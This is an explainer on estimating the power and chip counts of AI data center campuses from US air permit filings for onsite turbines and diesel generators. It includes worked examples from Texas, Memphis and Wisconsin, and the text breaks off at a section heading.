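# Estimating the size of AI clusters from air permits for onsite turbines and generators

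## What an air permit is and why an AI campus needs one

An air permit is a government authorization to build or run equipment that pollutes the air. In the United States, the Clean Air Act, the main federal air pollution law, requires permits for power plants, refineries and factories. Most large data centers need them too, because their owners keep engines or turbines on site that burn diesel or natural gas. To get a permit, the owner gives the air agency a list of these machines with their ratings and expected emissions. Companies that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models seldom publish how many chips a site holds, but this list gives a rough idea of how much electricity the chips need.

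### Backup, bridge power and permanent supply

Backup power is the oldest reason to burn fuel at a data center. Servers run day and night and an outage can destroy data, so operators install backup generators, usually diesel machines that run only during outages and tests. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, counted 10,500 of them at data centers in Northern Virginia, with a combined capacity of nearly 27 gigawatts (GW), according to CleanTechnica's *EPA Proposes Air Pollution Exemption “Deal” for Data Centers* (2026). That averages about 2.6 megawatts (MW) per generator.

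Bridge power is onsite generation that a campus uses until its grid connection is ready. Vantage Data Centers has run a site in Virginia this way since September 2025. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that the local utility had told Vantage a connection was many years off, so the company trucked in eight gas turbines, which currently supply all of the site's power. This electricity is expensive, but the research firm SemiAnalysis argues that paying twice as much, or accepting 30 percent lower efficiency, is still an easy choice when a gigawatt of AI computing can earn $100 billion a year.

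Other developers want permanent supply. Latitude Media reported that Joule has announced a Utah campus with 1.3 GW of onsite generation that would stay "islanded" (entirely separate from the local grid). Bridge power and permanent supply are both behind-the-meter generation, in which the campus uses power made on or beside its own land that never passes through the utility's meter.

Most of this capacity is still only planned. In March 2026, the energy research firm BloombergNEF counted 2 GW of onsite gas power operating at data centers worldwide and about 114 GW planned, with almost 90 percent of the projects in the United States, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Cleanview expects operating capacity to reach between 2.8 and 3.2 GW by the end of the year.

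A turbine or generator can change roles. Vantage, for example, plans to connect to the grid eventually and could then keep its turbines as backup. A campus can also have turbines for daily power and diesel generators in case the turbines fail, so adding their capacities together counts the same servers twice.

### From machines to chips

The amount of computing at a campus limits what its owner can train there, or how many users it can serve. Outsiders often cannot tell which company is using a campus, because AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from Oracle, Amazon and others, and the arrangement at a given site is often secret, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Epoch AI is a research group that keeps a public database of large AI data centers. It estimates that the database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a 90 percent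 confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Its analysts work mostly from satellite images, company statements and permits.

Permits have two advantages over the other evidence. An owner normally applies before building, so the file can describe a campus that doesn't exist yet. The numbers are also hard to keep private, because the Clean Air Act gives emissions data no confidential treatment and an emissions figure is difficult to check without knowing the size of the engine. The federal rule for stationary diesel engines, in eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations), states that emissions data are not confidential in the reports owners send to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

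The estimate then runs through five quantities:

machines → nameplate capacity → facility power → IT power → chips

Suppose an application lists 100 diesel generators, each with a nameplate capacity (the maximum electrical output assigned by its maker) of 2.5 MW, for a total of 250 MW. If the owner bought just enough generators to power the whole data center, then its facility power, the most electricity it can draw, is also 250 MW. Some of that power goes to cooling and electrical losses, and the rest, called IT power, reaches the computing equipment. The ratio of facility power capacity to IT power capacity is called peak power usage effectiveness (peak PUE). Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. At 1.4, the campus has about 179 MW of IT power.

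The last step is to divide by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network around it. Epoch AI uses an overhead factor of 1.74, taken from an Nvidia server design, so a chip that draws 1 kilowatt on its own needs 1.74 kilowatts in total. The campus would hold about 103,000 such chips.

Most of the risk in this estimate comes from assuming that the generators match the facility's peak load. Owners often do size their backup that way, but Epoch AI finds that some install much less, and that this is increasingly true of the largest AI data centers. If the 100 diesels cover only half the campus, the campus has about 206,000 chips. Planned turbines may also end up without gas, and then they can't power any chips. According to Cleanview, New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline meant to fuel a 2.45 GW plant for one of OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate campuses.

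### The permit system

State and local air agencies issue most air permits for data centers, under programs that meet federal minimum requirements, according to EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*. A campus may need a construction permit before the owner builds and an operating permit to run the equipment afterwards. The federal construction permit program is called New Source Review. Title V, the main federal operating permit, applies to sources that could emit more than 100 tons of a pollutant a year, and it requires extra testing and regular compliance reports. The construction permit is more useful for estimating size because it comes first and the agency needs the equipment list to decide whether to issue it.

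How hard that permit is to get depends on the source's potential to emit, which is the most pollution it could release in a year at full capacity within any enforceable limits in its permit. The federal definition, in eCFR's *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, treats pollution controls and caps on running hours or fuel as part of the source's design if the government can enforce them. A source whose potential to emit is above the threshold falls under the strict rules even if its actual emissions are lower, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers*.

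NOx (nitrogen oxides) is usually the pollutant that determines whether turbines and generators count as a major or minor source. ICAC's *Avoiding Air Permitting Pitfalls* (2025), a presentation by a trade group of pollution-control companies, gives the usual thresholds. Engines and simple-cycle turbines, which vent their hot exhaust, become a major source at 250 tons a year. For combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat to make steam and more electricity, the threshold is 100 tons. Sources that emit less are minor. In areas that fail federal air standards, the threshold depends on how polluted the air is.

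The agency counts machines together if they are on adjoining land, under one owner's control and in the same industry, so an owner cannot avoid the threshold by applying for each generator separately. If a separate power company owns the turbines, the campus may therefore have two permit files, and a reader who finds only one will miss the equipment listed in the other.

A new major source in an area that meets the air standards needs a Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) permit. The applicant has to model the effect on local air and meet an emission limit called best available control technology. The agency sets this limit case by case at the lowest level it considers achievable, after weighing energy use, environmental effects and cost. For a gas turbine, the review has to consider selective catalytic reduction (SCR), an exhaust treatment that removes most NOx. ICAC puts the process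 at 12 to 36 months, and the owner cannot start building the polluting equipment until it has the permit.

In principle, the permit file should exist before the turbines are installed, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had 35 turbines standing in Memphis before it held any permit. According to the law firm Clark Hill, EPA has also suggested that temporary turbines might count as mobile engines and so fall outside New Source Review.

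Three years is a long time in AI, so many owners would rather avoid major-source status. A synthetic minor source is one that could exceed the threshold if it ran at full capacity, but whose owner accepts enforceable limits that keep it below. Most emergency generators at large data centers have permits of this kind, according to Williams Mullen's *Frequently Asked Air Questions (FAAQs)* (2026), an explainer by another law firm. The drawback for outsiders is that minor-source permits get less public scrutiny. They may get even less if EPA drops the federal requirement that states give notice and hold hearings before issuing them, as it has proposed to do, S&P Global reported.

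### How 200 generators stay under 250 tons

A table from an unrelated industry is enough to show how the limits work. Arglass Yamamura's *Emergency Generator Emissions* (2023) covers two 1,000-kilowatt diesel generators at a glass plant in Valdosta, Georgia, each of which emits 19.3 pounds of NOx an hour at full load. Imagine a campus with 200 of the same machines, or 200 MW. Together they emit 3,860 pounds an hour, which is 1.93 US tons. The yearly total depends entirely on the hours:

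annual tons = number of generators × pounds per hour × hours per year ÷ 2,000

| Hours per generator per year | NOx from 200 generators (tons per year) |
|---|---|
| 8,760 (every hour of the year) | 16,907 |
| 500 (EPA's default for emergency generators) | 965 |
| 129 | 249 |
| 51 | 98 |

At the default of 500 hours per generator, the campus's potential NOx emissions are almost four times the 250-ton threshold for a major source. An enforceable cap of 129 hours per generator brings them below 250 tons, so the campus needs no PSD permit for NOx. A cap of 51 hours also keeps the campus below the Title V threshold. Neither cap requires the owner to remove generators or add exhaust treatment.

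The 500-hour default comes from *Calculating Potential to Emit (PTE) for Emergency Generators* (Seitz, 1995), EPA's guidance to its regional offices. Assuming 8,760 hours a year made little sense for a generator that runs only when utility power is out, so EPA recommended adding the hours without utility power to the hours of maintenance, with 500 as a reasonable worst case. Local agencies can choose a different number. The San Francisco Bay Area's air district presumes 100 hours (BAAQMD, *Calculating Potential to Emit for Emergency Backup Power Generators*, 2019), which puts the 200 generators at 193 tons.

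Permits often give a fleet of generators a shared allowance of operating hours. In an example from Williams Mullen, 50 generators share 3,000 hours a year. That averages 60 hours each, so running every generator through one outage of two and a half days would use up the year's allowance. Some owners prefer a cap on fuel, which accounts for generators burning less at part load.

Annual tonnage is therefore a bad guide to the size of a campus, which is better estimated from the number and rating of the machines. If 51 of the Georgia machines each run 500 hours a year, together they emit about 246 tons of NOx. If 200 of them each run 129 hours, they emit about 249 tons. The two permits would have nearly the same NOx limit, but the second would cover about four times as many megawatts.

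### Permitted hours and actual hours

Federal engine rules set limits separate from any cap in the permit. Under the diesel rule in eCFR, an emergency generator may run without a time limit in an emergency, such as a grid failure, and up to 100 hours a year for maintenance and readiness testing. Up to 50 of those hours may go to other non-emergency use, though generally not to reduce the owner's peak demand or earn money from the grid. A generator that is run outside these rules loses its emergency classification and must meet the stricter standards for non-emergency engines.

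In spring and summer 2026, the US Department of Energy issued orders that could require data centers to run their backup generators during extreme heat, as a last resort before the most severe grid alert. EPA treats running under those orders as emergency operation, so the engine rules set no limit on the hours. However, a cap in a synthetic minor permit can still limit operation, even during a real outage, as the example of the 50 generators shows.

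Backup generators usually emit far less than their permits allow. *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024), citing a state report, says that backup generators at Virginia data centers emitted about 7 percent of their permitted amount in 2023, mostly during maintenance that often took 10 to 20 hours a year. At some data centers in Quincy, Washington, the share was between 3 and 12 percent. A generator that runs for 15 hours and one that runs through a week-long blackout can have identical permits. A permit is therefore good evidence of how large a load the owner wanted to be able to carry, but it is nearly useless for estimating how much electricity the servers used last month.

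Turbines that supply daily power run far more, but their permits also set only an upper limit and don't show actual output. Conventional power plants often have a second record, because fossil-fuel units above 25 MW that sell electricity generally fall under the federal Acid Rain Program, which requires continuous emissions monitoring and regular reports (ICAC). In July 2026, however, EPA (2026) issued guidance that the program does not apply to plants with no connection to a public grid, so islanded campuses are exempt from its monitoring requirements.

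## Finding the application and reading the equipment list

No national database holds every air permit application, so the first step is to find out which agency covers the site. It is usually a state agency, such as the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) or Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ), but Memphis falls under the Shelby County Health Department, and California divides the work among local air districts. A news story or satellite image normally narrows the location to a county, which is enough to identify the agency.

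### The name on the application

Microsoft applies for some permits in its own name, but the applicant is often a little-known subsidiary or developer. For example, CTC Property LLC holds the permit for xAI's turbines in Memphis, and MZX Tech LLC applied for a permit for those in Mississippi.

One project can have several names. San Angelo LIVE!'s *Dove Creek Data Center Has Applied for a TCEQ Permit* also calls the project, a gas-powered campus in West Texas, the Beacon data center. Oil & Gas Watch, a news site run by an environmental group, adds a third name, the Westline Site. The list of pending applications that TCEQ (2026) generated in October gives the facility's name as "Westline 2335" and the applicant's as Westline TX Holdings LLC, so searching it for "Dove Creek", "Beacon" or "data center" would miss the project.

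Names also change while a file is open. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, appears in state records as the Longhorn Data Center, and its operating permit application began under Abilene DC 1, LLC. In August 2025, an environmental consultant notified TCEQ that the owner was now the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association, with a mailing address in Chicago (Meszaros, 2025, *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center*). Three months later, the site's developer, Crusoe Energy Systems LLC, applied for a new construction permit there. None of these names contains "OpenAI" or "Stargate". The contact details are more useful, because the association's general counsel has a crusoe.ai email address and a Crusoe director signed the forms.

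TCEQ also gives each site a regulated entity number, which begins with RN. Longhorn's number stayed the same under all three names, so it's a better search term than any of the names.

If the applicant is still unknown, other local records may have the name. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation keeps a register of building projects, where one entry names Crusoe as the owner of a 484,960-square-foot data center. Epoch AI has used a county tax abatement agreement for Crusoe's Goodnight campus, also in Texas. Parcel records identify the landowner, and EPA's facility registry helps match records of the same site under different names. UnGovr's *Data Center Data Sources*, which documents a public data center tracker, lists both as sources.

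A familiar name can also lead to the wrong file. The October list has a "Project Longhorn" from Schlachter Realty, and its permit number differs from the one for Crusoe's Longhorn Data Center. Comparing the addresses or coordinates should show whether two files are for the same place.

### Databases, notices and records requests

Searching by address works well in cities, but rural campuses may not have an address yet. Longhorn's form lists the street address as "N/A", then gives driving directions from Abilene and the site's latitude and longitude. Texas requires the coordinates, and pasting them into a satellite map is the quickest way to check that the application matches the campus.

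The documents a search finds depend heavily on the agency. In Texas, TCEQ's *Pending Air Permits* page leads to the full application packages for pending construction and operating permits, along with public notices and plain-language summaries. According to TCEQ's *Viewing and Understanding a Pending Application* (2024), each package has the newest documents at the front and the original application at the end. TCEQ takes the package down 30 days after it issues a construction permit and 60 days after it issues a Title V operating permit, so it's worth saving a copy.

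Most entries on the Texas list are concrete plants, cotton gins and refineries. Searching for permit numbers that start with GHGPSDTX, the prefix for PSD permits that cover greenhouse gases, narrows the October list to about 20 entries. These include Longhorn, Goodnight, Westline and Fermi America's campus near Amarillo, along with some chemical plants and gas export terminals.

Virginia posts issued permits online. Virginia DEQ (2024) approved a 21-page permit with 32 conditions for the Gainesville Crossing Data Campus. The permit identifies the application and its supplements by date but doesn't reproduce them, so a reader who wants the original calculations may have to request them under the state's freedom of information law.

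New Mexico posts both permit applications and technical reviews online, including Crusoe's application for gas engines in Lea County (Crusoe, 2024) and a review of a proposed fuel cell plant (New Mexico Environment Department, 2026). The reviews are useful because the agency's engineers restate the unit ratings and explain how the equipment fits together.

The State of Oklahoma's *Active Air Permit Application Listing* is a table of every application under review. It explains the code in each permit number: C is a construction permit, TV is a Title V permit, and AD is a request for the agency to decide whether the owner needs a permit. An AD entry can reveal a project whose owner hopes to avoid the permit process.

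California's records are more scattered. UnGovr draws on the air districts' registers, the state energy commission's dockets and CEQAnet (the state's database of environmental reviews).

Public notices can reveal an application that a database search missed. *Find, Track & Challenge TCEQ Permits for Data Centers* (Guerra and Rose, 2026) describes two notices in the ordinary Texas process. The applicant publishes the first in a local newspaper within 30 days of TCEQ's administrative review. The second follows the technical review and sets the deadline for comments. TCEQ must publish a formal response to the comments before it decides. Opponents' comments are worth reading because their attachments may include data sheets and expert calculations.

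Some notices refer to a file available only on paper. In April 2026, Shelby County Health Department's *Public Notice* (2026) announced that CTC Property had applied for an operating permit at 3231 Paul R. Lowry Road in Memphis. Anyone who wanted to read the application had to visit the department's office during business hours.

The last resort is a public records request. Guerra and Rose advise allowing ten business days for a reply in Texas and suggest asking for emails between TCEQ and the applicant and for technical documents that aren't online. A request should give the street address and every known company name.

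A records request that turns up no permit applications doesn't prove that a site has no turbines or generators. In July 2024, lawyers requested records for xAI's Memphis address, and the county replied on August 1 that there were no construction or operating permit applications. Memphis Community Against Pollution's *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (2024), a letter from several local groups, reported at least 18 turbines there later in August.

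### Texas permits without public notice

Two kinds of Texas permit make a campus much harder to find. A permit by rule is a set of conditions the state has already written for a common type of small source, such as a dry cleaner. A standard permit also has prewritten conditions but can cover larger equipment, including some gas power plants. The owner claims or registers for either permit without a case-by-case review. Guerra and Rose say that neither requires public notice for data center generators and turbines.

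Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build* found that at least 38 Texas data centers had received these minor permits since 2024, covering more than 2,100 backup diesel generators, or about 55 per site. Texas can also issue standard permits very quickly. Environmental Integrity Project's *A Pollution Footprint the Size of Texas* (2025) found at least two cases in which the state authorized a gas power plant within 48 hours of the application, so someone who checked the state's website once a week could miss the whole process.

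The owners of more than half of the data centers in Floodlight's analysis estimated NOx emissions just below the level that would have required public input and a closer review. A Vantage site near San Antonio got permission to emit 99.8 tons a year, where the threshold was 100. As with the Georgia generators, the tonnage mostly indicates which threshold the owner wanted to avoid.

The first permit can also cover only a small part of the campus. At Abilene, Crusoe got minor permits for 10 turbines and 62 diesel generators, then applied a year later for 41 more turbines. An estimate based on the first file would have been far too low. Former regulators told Floodlight that the state should have required a major permit from the start. TCEQ replied that it issues only permits that comply with state and federal rules.

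Owners can split a campus by company as well as by date. In a July 2026 legal notice, the Environmental Integrity Project (2026) alleged that a partnership in Texas had obtained minor permits by treating each data center and the power plant beside it as separate sources.

Some standard permits are too narrow to authorize a large power plant. TCEQ's *Air Quality Standard Permit for Natural Gas Electric Generating Units* (2025) covers at most six engines, each limited to 400 hours a year, and excludes turbines. But TCEQ (2025) introduced it as an alternative to an older standard permit for power generation, which remains available, so a reader who finds a standard permit should check which one it is.

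Records of these permits are in TCEQ's Central Registry, which can be searched by site number. The list of pending applications includes standard permits but not permits by rule. A later operating permit can also help. TCEQ's draft *Federal Operating Permit* for Longhorn incorporates the site's permits by rule and standard permits and lists them in an attachment. However, the machines may already be running by the time an operating permit reaches the draft stage.

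### What is in a typical application

Applications differ in layout, but most contain the same parts. Will-Power's (2026) application for a gas power plant in Utah opens with an executive summary, and its appendices contain the state's forms, the emission calculations and the analysis of pollution controls. Crusoe's New Mexico application also includes a dispersion modeling report, which predicts how pollution will spread from the exhaust stacks. The emission calculations are usually the best place to start, because the consultant has to enter the size, fuel use and operating hours of each type of machine.

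The air permit application that Crusoe filed in January 2026 for its Goodnight campus is a good example of how much an application can contain. Crusoe is building the campus near Claude, Texas, and Google has confirmed that it is a partner. Cleanview's *The Role of Natural Gas in Google's Data Center Expansion* (2026) describes the application.

**Site plan and buildings.** The plan shows where the buildings and exhaust stacks will stand, and may include buildings not yet under construction. Goodnight has six buildings. The utility grid supplies buildings 1 to 4, while the gas plant alone supplies buildings 5 and 6 and can back up building 4. These details show which servers each group of turbines or generators supports.

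Each row of the equipment table normally has a unit number, a make and model, and a rating. The Goodnight campus has 20 gas turbines with a combined capacity of 933 MW, or about 47 MW each. All are based on General Electric's LM6000, but ProEnergy makes 13 and Dynamis makes seven, each under its own model name, so a search for "LM6000" in another company's file might find nothing. The campus also has 173 Caterpillar backup diesels with a total capacity of 519 MW, and ten more diesels for restarting the gas plant without help from the grid.

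**Heat input** is the fuel energy that a machine burns per hour, usually in millions of British thermal units (MMBtu/h). The **requested hours** show what the machine is for: a turbine with 8,760 hours a year can supply daily power, while a diesel generator with 100 is for backup. Crusoe wrote that it intends to run the Goodnight turbines at full load all the time and to switch some off if the campus needs less power.

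**Emission tables.** These usually give pounds per hour and tons per year. If the hours are missing, rearranging the formula used for the Georgia generators gives them:

hours per year = tons per year × 2,000 ÷ pounds per hour

The Texas standard permit for gas engines shows that dividing the annual emissions limit by the hourly one gives a good estimate of permitted operating hours. It allows each engine 1.62 pounds of NOx an hour and 0.32 tons a year, which works out to 395 hours a year. The permit's actual limit is 400 hours, and the gap comes from rounding in the emissions figures.

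**Control equipment.** Goodnight's turbines will have SCR for NOx and oxidation catalysts for carbon monoxide and organic compounds. If an application doesn't mention SCR clearly, ammonia in the emission table is a strong clue, because SCR works by injecting ammonia into the exhaust and some escapes. Goodnight's ammonia total is 461.8 tons a year.

**Phases.** An application may cover buildings that will open years apart, or only the latest addition to a site. Dates and building numbers help separate the machines for the first phase from those for later phases.

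A plain-language summary is a poor substitute for the full application. TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* for Longhorn gives annual totals for seven kinds of pollutant but omits the machine count, megawatts and greenhouse gases. The Goodnight summary includes greenhouse gases, which is enough for a rough estimate.

### Recovering megawatts when the rating is missing

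Sometimes the full file doesn't give a rating either. Sharka's *Title V O4262 Permit Renewal* (2025), for a data center in Midlothian, Texas, puts TCEQ's forms in a confidential appendix. The emissions data should still be public, so a reader may be able to estimate the rating from fuel use or pollution.

**From heat input.** This is the most reliable method. The heat rate is the fuel energy that a machine needs for each kilowatt-hour of electricity, so dividing heat input by heat rate gives the power output:

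MW = heat input (MMBtu/h) × 1,000 ÷ heat rate (Btu/kWh)

The Memphis letter lists the Solar SMT-130, a mobile gas turbine that xAI used, with a heat input of about 154 MMBtu/h and a heat rate of 9,630 Btu/kWh. Dividing the first by the second gives 16 MW, the same as the maker's rating.

The heat rate comes from the maker's data sheet, so the method depends on identifying the model or at least the type of turbine. Even then, the estimate can be wrong. A West Virginia application cited in the letter lists 170 MMBtu/h for the stationary version of the same turbine, and dividing that by the heat rate of 9,630 Btu/kWh gives 17.7 MW, about 10 percent too high. The likely reason is that turbine makers usually quote the lower heating value, which leaves out the heat carried away by water vapor in the exhaust, while US permits usually use the higher heating value, which is about 11 percent greater.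 The permit's heat input and the maker's heat rate need to be on the same basis before dividing.

Choosing the wrong type of turbine causes a much larger error. A TCEQ permit covers two Siemens combined-cycle units, each with an average heat input of 3,758 MMBtu/h and a rating of 620 MW. Their heat rate is low, about 6,060 Btu/kWh, because these plants make extra electricity from exhaust heat. Using the SMT-130's heat rate would give 390 MW per unit, 37 percent too low.

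**From greenhouse gases.** This method needs only the annual total. A simple-cycle gas turbine emits roughly 0.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour (MWh). Permits use US tons, which are 0.907 tonnes, so the formula is:

MW = tons per year × 0.907 ÷ 0.5 ÷ hours per year

The Spanish-language summary of the Goodnight application, TCEQ's *Resumen en Lenguaje Sencillo del Permiso Inicial de Revisión de Nuevas Fuentes*, lists emissions of 4,594,980 US tons a year, or about 4.17 million tonnes. At 0.5 tonnes per MWh, that is 8.3 million MWh a year, which averages about 950 MW over 8,760 hours. The application gives 933 MW, so the estimate is 2 percent too high. Without the conversion from US tons, it would have been 1,049 MW.

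Goodnight suits the method unusually well because its turbines are simple-cycle and Crusoe plans to run them at full load all year. The 173 backup diesels would add less than 1 percent to the total if they all ran for 100 hours.

GW Ranch, Fermi America and a plant at a former coal site in Pennsylvania are larger projects and a harder test. Deceleration's *‘Largest Power Project’ in U.S. Brings Record-Setting Pollution Permit to West Texas* gives the figures for GW Ranch, and Oil & Gas Watch's *Massive gas powered data center in Permian Basin* gives them for the other two.

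| Project | Greenhouse gases (million US tons a year) | Estimate (GW) | Stated capacity (GW) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodnight | 4.6 | 0.95 | 0.93 | +2% |
| GW Ranch | 33 | 6.8 | 7.65 | −11% |
| Fermi America | 24 | 5.0 | 6 | −17% |
| Pennsylvania plant | 17.5 | 3.6 | 4.5 | −19% |

All three estimates are too low, probably because the plants will use some turbines that are more efficient than assumed or won't run every machine all year. The error could be larger for a plant using the Siemens units above, which would emit about 0.32 tonnes per MWh. Assuming 0.5 would make that plant look 36 percent smaller than it is. If a permit limits the turbines to half the year and the reader assumes they run continuously, the estimate will be half the true capacity.

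The method is still useful for a campus like Westline, whose developers plan to use gas engines. Oil & Gas Watch reports that the campus could emit over 9.7 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. That implies about 2 GW, or perhaps 2.5 GW if the estimate is off by as much as the one for Pennsylvania.

A good estimate of the power plant can still be a poor estimate of the campus. Cleanview puts Goodnight's data center capacity at about 1,030 MW. If the six buildings are the same size, buildings 5 and 6 together need about 340 MW, but the gas plant that supplies them can generate 933 MW. Either those two buildings are much larger than the others or the plant has far more capacity than they need.

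**From NOx.** This is the least reliable method. The federal standard for mid-sized gas turbines sets a NOx limit of 25 parts per million (ppm) in the exhaust, or alternatively 1.2 pounds per MWh. If a turbine has no SCR and emits at that level, then:

MW = tons per year × 2,000 ÷ hours per year ÷ 1.2

The two limits are only roughly equivalent. For a turbine as efficient as the SMT-130, 25 ppm is about 1.0 pound per MWh, so using 1.2 would make the estimate nearly 20 percent too low.

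SCR makes the error much larger. Goodnight's 552.1 tons of NOx a year is 126 pounds an hour, and dividing by 1.2 pounds per MWh gives 105 MW, about a ninth of the real capacity. The application's totals imply about 0.135 pounds per MWh, or around 3 ppm. A reader who knew about the SCR but not the exact limit might reasonably guess 2.5 ppm, which gives 1,050 MW, or 5 ppm, which gives 525 MW.

NOx works better for engines if the permit has both an hourly limit and a limit per unit of output. The Texas engine permit allows 1.62 pounds an hour and 0.5 grams per horsepower-hour. Dividing the first limit by the second gives a maximum of about 1,470 horsepower, or 1.1 MW of mechanical power. The carbon monoxide limits give almost exactly the same number.

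### Common misreadings

**Engine permits often give mechanical power**, measured at the shaft before the generator turns it into electricity. Crusoe's New Mexico application lists twelve 2,500-horsepower engines. One horsepower is 0.746 kilowatts, so each engine produces 1.86 MW at the shaft and about 1.8 MW of electricity. Together they generate 21 to 22 MW. Misreading 2,500 as kilowatts would give 30 MW. Official documents can also have the wrong unit. In 2023, Montana DEQ received a request to correct the units of measurement for a 2,500-horsepower engine at another Crusoe site.

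**Some of the engines listed don't generate electricity for servers.** Microsoft's *Abbreviated Application for Title V Operating Permit* for a San Antonio complex lists 73 diesel generators and three diesel fire pumps. The pumps don't count towards the megawatt total. Goodnight's ten restart diesels don't count either, because they are used to start the turbines.

**Units in the same table can have different ratings.** At the fuel cell plant that New Mexico reviewed, some units are rated at 325 kilowatts and a minority at 260. Multiplying the total number of units by the larger rating would overstate the plant's capacity.

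**An amendment may repeat machines from an earlier permit.** Crusoe applied in New Mexico to "add seven (7) for a total of twelve (12)" engines, so adding twelve to the five in the old permit would wrongly give seventeen. Virginia's Gainesville Crossing permit combines the conditions of earlier approvals, so also counting the generators in those older permits would count some twice. Matching unit or serial numbers is the safest check.

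**The first equipment list may be out of date.** The owner of Gainesville Crossing applied in March 2024, then sent the agency at least eight supplements before the agency issued the permit in October. Any of them could have changed the equipment. In a Texas package the original application is at the back, so a reader who opens the thickest document first may be reading the oldest one. It makes sense to start with the final permit, if there is one, and use the application to fill in the details.

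**A permitted machine may not exist.** A permit from Montana DEQ (2024) lets Crusoe install "up to six" Waukesha engines "or equivalent" to power a data center, each rated at 2,500 horsepower "or less". Crusoe could comply by installing one small engine. The number of permitted machines can also fall, as it did in Memphis when CTC Property asked to cut its permitted turbines from 15 to 12.

At Goodnight, Cleanview's satellite images from February 2026 showed two finished buildings and four under construction, but no gas turbines. TCEQ's October list still had the application in technical review. The application described a planned 933 MW power plant in detail, but none of that capacity could yet be counted as power for chips.

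## Estimating campus power from diesel backup generators

According to Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom*, nearly all data centers so far have diesel backup, usually in units of 2 to 4 MW. If a campus gets its electricity from the grid, these generators are often the only machines in its air permit that help estimate its size.

If the owner sized the backup for the facility's peak load, as Epoch AI finds is common, the estimate needs four numbers:

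facility power = (generators − spares) × rating × allowed loading

The equipment list gives the number of generators and their rating. Owners buy spares in case some generators fail to start. *VA DEQ pollution from data centers* (2026), a post on the political blog Blue Virginia, points out that total generator capacity exceeds the load for this reason. Allowed loading is the share of each generator's rating at which the owner plans to run it. Engineers often leave some headroom because the load can jump when cooling equipment restarts after an outage.

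An air agency mainly needs to know how much the engines could pollute, so the permit may not state how many are spares or how heavily they would be loaded. If it doesn't, the reader has to assume both.

### Spare generators

Engineers use N for the number of generators that a load needs. A site with N+1 has one extra, so it can still carry the load if any one generator fails. A site with 2N has two sets, each able to carry the whole load.

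N+1 is ambiguous because an owner can apply it to a whole campus or to each small group of generators. If three generators supply a data hall and a fourth stands by, the hall has N+1, but a quarter of its generators are spares. Owners need fewer spares if the halls share them, so that a spare can replace a failed generator in any of those halls.

The choice of scheme can change the estimate by a factor of two. Maryland Department of the Environment's *Final Determination Concerning a Permit-to-Construct Application* (2026) covers an Amazon campus in Frederick with 92 emergency generators of 2,750 kilowatts each. The table shows the load the generators could carry under different schemes, any of which Amazon might be using.

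| Scheme | Working generators | Load at full rating (MW) | Load at 90% of rating (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spares | 92 | 253 | 228 |
| N+1 for the whole campus | 91 | 250 | 225 |
| Four spares shared by all halls | 88 | 242 | 218 |
| N+1 in groups of four | 69 | 190 | 171 |
| 2N | 46 | 127 | 114 |

In some designs, no generator is labeled as a spare. All of them run during an outage, each at only 75 percent of its rating, so that the others can take over if one fails. The unused quarter is the reserve, so subtracting another quarter for spares would count it twice. If the application includes an electrical diagram, it may show which design the owner chose.

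### A worked example: Microsoft in Wisconsin

Microsoft's *Construction Permit Application (MKE16/17 Data Center) and Modification of MKE 3B Permit* (2024) covers two neighboring data centers in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. Microsoft wanted to build MKE16/17 and to add SCR to the generators at MKE 3B, which was already under construction. The application lists these engines:

| Data center | Core generators | Administrative generators | Fire pumps |
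|---|---|---|---|
| MKE 3B | 39 of 3,000 kW | 1 of 500 kW | 2 |
| MKE16/17 | 39 of 3,000 kW | 1 of 1,000 kW | 2 |

The estimate can leave out the fire pumps and the two administrative units, which add only 1.5 MW. That leaves 78 core generators with a total nameplate capacity of 234 MW. This application already includes the 39 generators from MKE 3B's earlier permit.

The spares and loading in these three estimates are assumptions, not Microsoft's figures:

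- **High:** no spares and full loading. 78 × 3 MW = 234 MW.
- **Central:** about one generator in ten is a spare, and the rest run at 90 percent. 70 × 3 MW × 0.9 = 189 MW.
- **Low:** 2N, with the working set at 90 percent. 39 × 3 MW × 0.9 = 105 MW.

All three estimates are far too low. Microsoft calls the campus Fairwater, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* puts its first building, which became operational in April 2026, at 369 MW of IT power. With a peak PUE of 1.2, that is about 443 MW of facility power. Wisconsin Public Radio reports a similar figure, 450 MW, for the first phase of Microsoft's data centers there. All 78 generators at full output could supply only about half of the power that building needs. If the building is MKE 3B, as the construction dates suggest, its 39 generators could supply about a quarter.

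Epoch AI's figure could be wrong, and its projections for Fairwater have changed a lot. In *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025), Epoch AI projected that the campus would have four buildings and need 3.3 GW by late 2027. It now projects eleven buildings and about 2.7 GW of facility power by mid-2028. But Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Dividing its figure for the first building by 1.4 still gives about 316 MW, more than all the generators in the application could supply.

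The application may also not list all of the campus's backup power. A table by Clean Wisconsin, an environmental group, lists 186 diesel generators for Microsoft in Mount Pleasant. If each is a 3 MW unit, they total 558 MW. That would be enough for the first building, but only about a fifth of the load that Epoch AI projects for 2028.

### Testing the rule on national and state totals

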